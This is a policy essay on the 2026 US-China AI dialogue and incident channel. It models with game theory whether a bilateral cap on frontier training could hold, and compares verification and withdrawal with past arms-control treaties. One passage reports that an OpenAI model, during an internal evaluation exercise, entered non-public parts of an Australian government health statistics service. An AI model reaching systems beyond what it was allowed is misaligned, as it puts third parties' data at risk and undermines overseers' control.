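At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. The summit came at a tense time. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale"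 campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

The dialogue began in September as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

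Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. The two governments announced a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026, has the Chinese version). The White House called the dialogue "Super Intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept the term AI.

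Neither government presents the dialogue as a way to govern AI for the world. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken the same position in Geneva. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

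Trump also said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position leaves room for a bargain between two governments, and may even make one more attractive to him. But a cap lasting several years would also have to bind developers in South Korea, France and Japan, and Trump would find it awkward to ask their governments to accept one while opposing global rules.

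### The exchange due by November

There is no public evidence that the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The governments had not announced a date with less than two weeks of November left, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

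Officials may have held the exchange quietly during the Shenzhen summit. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's later remarks mentions such a session. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for that month.

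Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific measures. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Stage of a deal | What the two governments had done by early December 2026 |
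|---|---|
| Talks | Met in Geneva in 2024 and New York in September 2026; no sign of the November round |
| Commitment | Endorsed human control over nuclear launches, and over major military action by the American account; agreed to set up an incident channel; set no limit on training |
| Checking | Nothing |
| Exit | Nothing, since no binding commitment exists to leave |

### Deciding what counts as an incident

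The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but neither government has said publicly what it is for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

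Chinese negotiators seem to have recognised these gaps. They told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account suggested that the two countries define what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents a government must report and how quickly, and agree on what would happen if a government failed to report one.

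That last point matters because a government that admits a model has escaped its developer's control also reveals something about the model and about its own weaknesses, so it may prefer to wait and hope nobody notices. The channel also connects only Washington and Beijing. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records about individuals. The Australian government most needed to know about this, but it has no access to the channel.

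A hotline also does no good if the other side will not answer. In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary then asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused the call.

Abiri called the channel a good first step but pointed out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent included pre-release checks in the expected American agenda for November, but China's public summary did not mention them. A shared pre-release requirement would be the first real commitment on frontier AI, and each side would want to know whether the other was meeting it.

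### Why a promise between rivals can hold

In game theory, a promise can hold without a court to enforce it if the two sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose in every period each side either keeps a cap on training or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each gets R, the reward for cooperation. If only one breaks it, that side gets T, the temptation. If both break it, each gets P. The cap is tempting to break but worth having if T is greater than R and R is greater than P.

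Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 next period is worth 9 now. Let k be the number of periods before the other side detects cheating, after which it also resumes training, and both race from then on. A side that keeps the deal gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets T for k periods and P ever after, worth

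[T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ]/(1 − δ).

Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With invented values of 5 for T, 3 for R and 1 for P, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side detects cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.84, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. The next table treats one period as a month and shows the equivalent patience over a year.

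| Months before detection | Smallest δ that keeps the deal | Equivalent weight on a gain one year away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Less than 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

If cheating were detected within a month, even very short-sighted governments would keep the deal, but if detection took two years, both would have to value next year's security nearly three-quarters as much as this year's to keep it. Better inspections can therefore make up for impatience, which is useful when a president may have only a few years left in office.

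Some kinds of cheating could realistically take about four months. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips would need about that long to perform 10²⁶ operations at the efficiency assumed for the MIRI draft treaty. A site with 1,000 chips would need more than three years, so inspectors would have much longer to find it.

The model assumes that one discovery of cheating ends the deal for good, which would be dangerous if the evidence were ever wrong. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, the deal would have only a 30% chance of lasting five years. A temporary suspension would be safer because the deal could survive a mistake. In the example, a cheat caught after one period has gained 2 and then loses 2 in every period of retaliation. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 when the retaliation never ends, so both sides would need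 to be a little more patient.

Both sides must also prefer a mutual halt to a race. A government that expects to win may prefer the race, and then no amount of inspection would persuade it to accept a cap.

### If one side could win before the other noticed

The threat to resume training deters cheating only if it would restore something like the old balance. Suppose instead that the cheat's secret model speeds up its own research so much that the rival cannot catch up. After discovery the cheat then gets W in each period, not P, and the condition becomes

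δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − W).

If W, the cheating government's payoff per period after discovery, is 2 and detection takes four periods, the deal holds only if δ, the weight a government gives the next period relative to the current one, is at least 0.90. If W is 3, the same as the reward for cooperating, no δ below 1 is enough, because the cheating government gains before discovery and loses nothing afterwards. If W is above 3, a more patient government has a stronger incentive to cheat because it cares more about a permanent lead.

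Even a chance of a lasting lead can remove the deterrent to cheating. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 10 per period and a failed attempt leaves the cheat with 1. A 22% chance of success then gives an average of about 3, so a patient government again has no punishment to fear. A government that only suspects its rival of reasoning this way has a motive to cheat first.

Leads in AI have not lasted so far. Chinese companies have stayed within months of American ones, so if one side trained in secret for a few months, the other could probably catch up. Secret training would be much more dangerous if models could do most of the work of building their successors, because the leader might then keep speeding up. Supporters of a halt most want to prevent this situation, so the deal would be hardest to keep when they think it matters most.

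A verification system for a cap therefore has to detect cheating before the cheater benefits. Verification of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union did this once. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar, which it had never finished. The treaty survived partly because a radar that size takes years to build, whereas a developer with a data centre already running could start a forbidden training run in an afternoon.

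### What each side could see for itself

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and their 1972 agreements forbade them to interfere with those satellites. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because one with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, along with the substations and cooling equipment to match. But a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

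| What a government wants to know | What it can do alone | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Use satellite images, electricity data and intelligence | Small sites, and chips hidden among ordinary servers |
| How many chips the other side has | Study customs and company records | Smuggled chips and much domestic production |
| How capable released models are | Buy access or download the weights, then run tests | Models that the developer keeps to itself |
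| What the chips are doing | Very little, apart from espionage | The size and purpose of most training runs |
| Which new algorithms researchers have found | Read publications and talk to people who change jobs | Most secret work |

The two countries would not be equally able to check on each other. American officials can download and examine the best Chinese models, while leading American companies keep their weights secret. The United States also has more influence over the companies that make advanced chips, and so over their records. But China can learn a lot about American companies from securities filings, court cases and the press. Each side might think the other was better able to check.

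### What needs inspectors

Neither side can learn what the other's chips are doing without its cooperation. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips record occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings it used. An inspector could then choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat it on trusted chips and check that it produced the next snapshot. A developer that had secretly trained a different model would struggle to supply records that passed the test.

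Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a country falsified the records of 5% of its chips, an inspector who examined 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Sampling works only for chips the country has declared. To find an undeclared site, inspectors would need permission to search places the host country says are irrelevant.

Inspectors would also come close to valuable secrets, because repeating part of a training run requires access to the weights and some of the data. The two governments could build a joint test facility and erase its memory after each check, but each would worry that the other had hidden something in the machines. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even that.

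The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a model for limiting what inspectors see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years American inspectors stood at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check whether containers leaving the factory were large enough to hold a banned missile, and scan some of them with an imaging machine, without touring the production line. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips leaving a packaging plant without learning how the plant made them.

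But most of those plants are in Taiwan, and American companies run many data centres in other countries. The United States can't by itself give Chinese inspectors the right to enter a building in Malaysia. The INF Treaty had the same problem. Both superpowers kept missiles on allied territory, so inspections there needed the consent of seven other countries. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed an agreement with Washington to admit Soviet inspectors, and Czechoslovakia and East Germany made a similar one with Moscow.

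### When one party leaves

A two-party deal ends when either party leaves. Arms-control treaties usually require notice of withdrawal. The INF Treaty required six months, which was meant to give the other side time to prepare or to persuade the leaving party to stay. But the United States suspended its obligations when it announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and Russia suspended its own the next day.

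A notice period would help even less under an AI cap. If Washington announced that it would resume training in six months, Beijing would have to assume that American companies were already preparing their data and planning their runs, so it could not safely wait. Making it slower to restart training would help more than lengthening the notice period. For example, if each side had to store some of its chips under the other's seal, a government that decided to resume training would lose weeks moving and reinstalling them, and the broken seals would warn the other side.

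A deal with more members can also collapse when one of them leaves. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The other five wanted to continue, but they could not make up for what Iran lost to the sanctions, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. A cap on frontier AI could not survive the loss of China or the United States even if 100 other countries had signed it, whereas climate agreements can survive the loss of a large member because the others still reduce emissions.

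### Taiwan, chips and rare earths

The two governments may also abandon the deal over an unrelated dispute. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States. It also cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November. In July 2024, China broke off talks on nuclear risk over American arms sales to Taiwan.

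The AI talks have been tied to other disputes from the start. At Geneva the Chinese delegation brought up American restrictions, and the 2026 dialogue is part of the trade consultations. Export controls, including those on chips, have also become something the two countries could trade. After Busan, China suspended for a year its new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In return, the United States suspended its September rule on companies half owned by blacklisted ones.

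The September announcements packaged the AI channel with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, a two-month extension of the trade truce, coal purchases, rare earth shipments and better military communication, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi spoke in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control, then warned that Washington should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks.

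AsiaOne reported that three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had again restricted China's access to advanced chips, this time including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the relationship. China did not publicly break off the AI talks in response.

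In the repeated game, links of this kind are dangerous because they lower the weight a government puts on the future of the deal. Suppose that weight, δ, would otherwise be 0.95, but an unrelated crisis could end the deal in any period. The effective weight is then 0.95 multiplied by the chance that the deal survives each period. With a 10% risk of such a crisis per period, it is about 0.86, just above the 0.84 that the deal needs when detection takes four periods. With a 15% risk, it is 0.81, and each side does better to cheat.

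Linking issues can also hold a deal together. If a country that broke the cap also lost its trade truce, mutual defection would have a lower payoff, P. Lowering P from 1 to 0 reduces the δ needed at four periods from 0.84 to 0.80. The two governments would get this modest gain only if they punished cheating on AI with tariffs but did not leave the AI deal over quarrels about Taiwan. China's record suggests that it would find this separation hard to accept. It has repeatedly suspended talks to show displeasure because doing so does it little harm.

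Chips could be the most useful thing Washington has to offer, but their bargaining value may be falling. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it wanted to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If Beijing is willing to tolerate that delay, offering it second-best chips will not persuade it to accept much restraint.

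### The missing third power in the INF Treaty

By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. The treaty kept a class of weapons out of both arsenals for years, but it did not bind China, which kept building missiles in the banned range. In 2017 Harry Harris, the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it.

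Russia was dissatisfied too. Vladimir Putin said in 2007 that his country would find it hard to stay in the treaty while neighbours acquired such missiles. That October the two countries jointly invited others to join the ban, without success. Russia then broke the treaty. American officials later concluded that it had begun flight tests of a forbidden cruise missile in the late 2000s, several years after the factory inspections ended in 2001. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia until 2014.

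Trump cited Russia's cheating and China's absence when he announced in 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. Russia's violation was the formal reason, and it might have been enough by itself. But because of China's missiles, even a treaty that both parties obeyed would have been worth less to Washington every year, so American leaders had less reason to try to save it.

In the invented example, an outsider that catches up reduces R, the reward for keeping the deal. If R falls from 3 to 2, the δ needed when detection takes four periods rises from 0.84 to 0.93. If R falls to 1, neither side gains from restraint. A French or South Korean developer approaching the cap could lower R even if neither power cheated.

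China took about two decades to make the INF Treaty look like a bad bargain to Washington. If an AI cap were set at today's frontier, the estimates suggest that a third developer could reach it within a few years. A two-party cap might therefore lose support in the same way, but much sooner, before inspectors and officials were used to working together.

### Two-party agreements that lasted

Some agreements between Washington and Moscow held up much better. The two governments set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the 1967 war in the Middle East. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents at sea, including a ban on simulating attacks on each other's ships. Their naval officers met every year to go over complaints, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Since 1988 they have also had an agreement to notify each other of long-range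 missile launches.

These agreements had several advantages that an AI cap would lack. When a captain breaks the rules, the crew of the ship he endangers sees it at once, so k is close to zero. Neither navy gains much by risking a collision, and no third navy could give the other two a good reason to ram each other. The proposed AI incident channel resembles these agreements, so it has a reasonable chance of lasting if the two governments can agree on its purpose.

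Agreements that limited valuable weapons also lasted, though most ended in disputes. The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences for 30 years, through several changes of leader and a serious violation. The United States left in 2002, saying it needed protection from missiles that states outside the treaty, such as North Korea and Iran, might build. Countries outside the INF Treaty also gave one of its members a reason to leave.

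New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, failed for a different reason. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia gave up the inspections, which had become politically awkward, but said in 2023 that it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches, an arrangement that reduced the risk of an accidental war.

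| Agreement | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct line for crises | Still exists |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Safe conduct between navies | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Very few missile defences | The United States left in 2002, citing other states' missiles |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Ended in 2019 after Russian cheating and China's build-up |
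| New START, 2010 | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | Russia suspended it in 2023 over Ukraine; it expired in 2026 |

### Whether more members would have helped

China's membership would have removed one of Washington's complaints about the INF Treaty, but it would not have stopped Russia from cheating. The Soviet Union belonged to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. The convention had no inspectors, so having many members did little to expose the programme.

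Waiting for more members can also prevent a useful deal. China would have had to destroy most of its missile force to join the INF Treaty, which it was unwilling to do. If the superpowers had insisted in 1987 that China sign, they would probably have kept their own missiles. The Trump administration did insist on including China in 2020, when New START needed an extension. China stayed away from the talks in Vienna, and the Biden administration extended the treaty two days before it would have expired.

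Extra members would be more valuable in an AI deal if they could do something the two powers could not. South Korea's membership would bind a developer that might otherwise reach the cap. Malaysia could admit inspectors to data centres on its territory. The Netherlands could help punish Chinese cheating by stopping repairs to ASML's machines in China. It has no equally strong way to punish American cheating, though, and Beijing would notice the imbalance.

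The history also supports adding members in stages. The superpowers did not need China in their 1987 missile treaty, but they would have been wise to plan for when its missiles would matter. An AI cap could start with two members and set a date or capability level at which it would end unless other developers joined.
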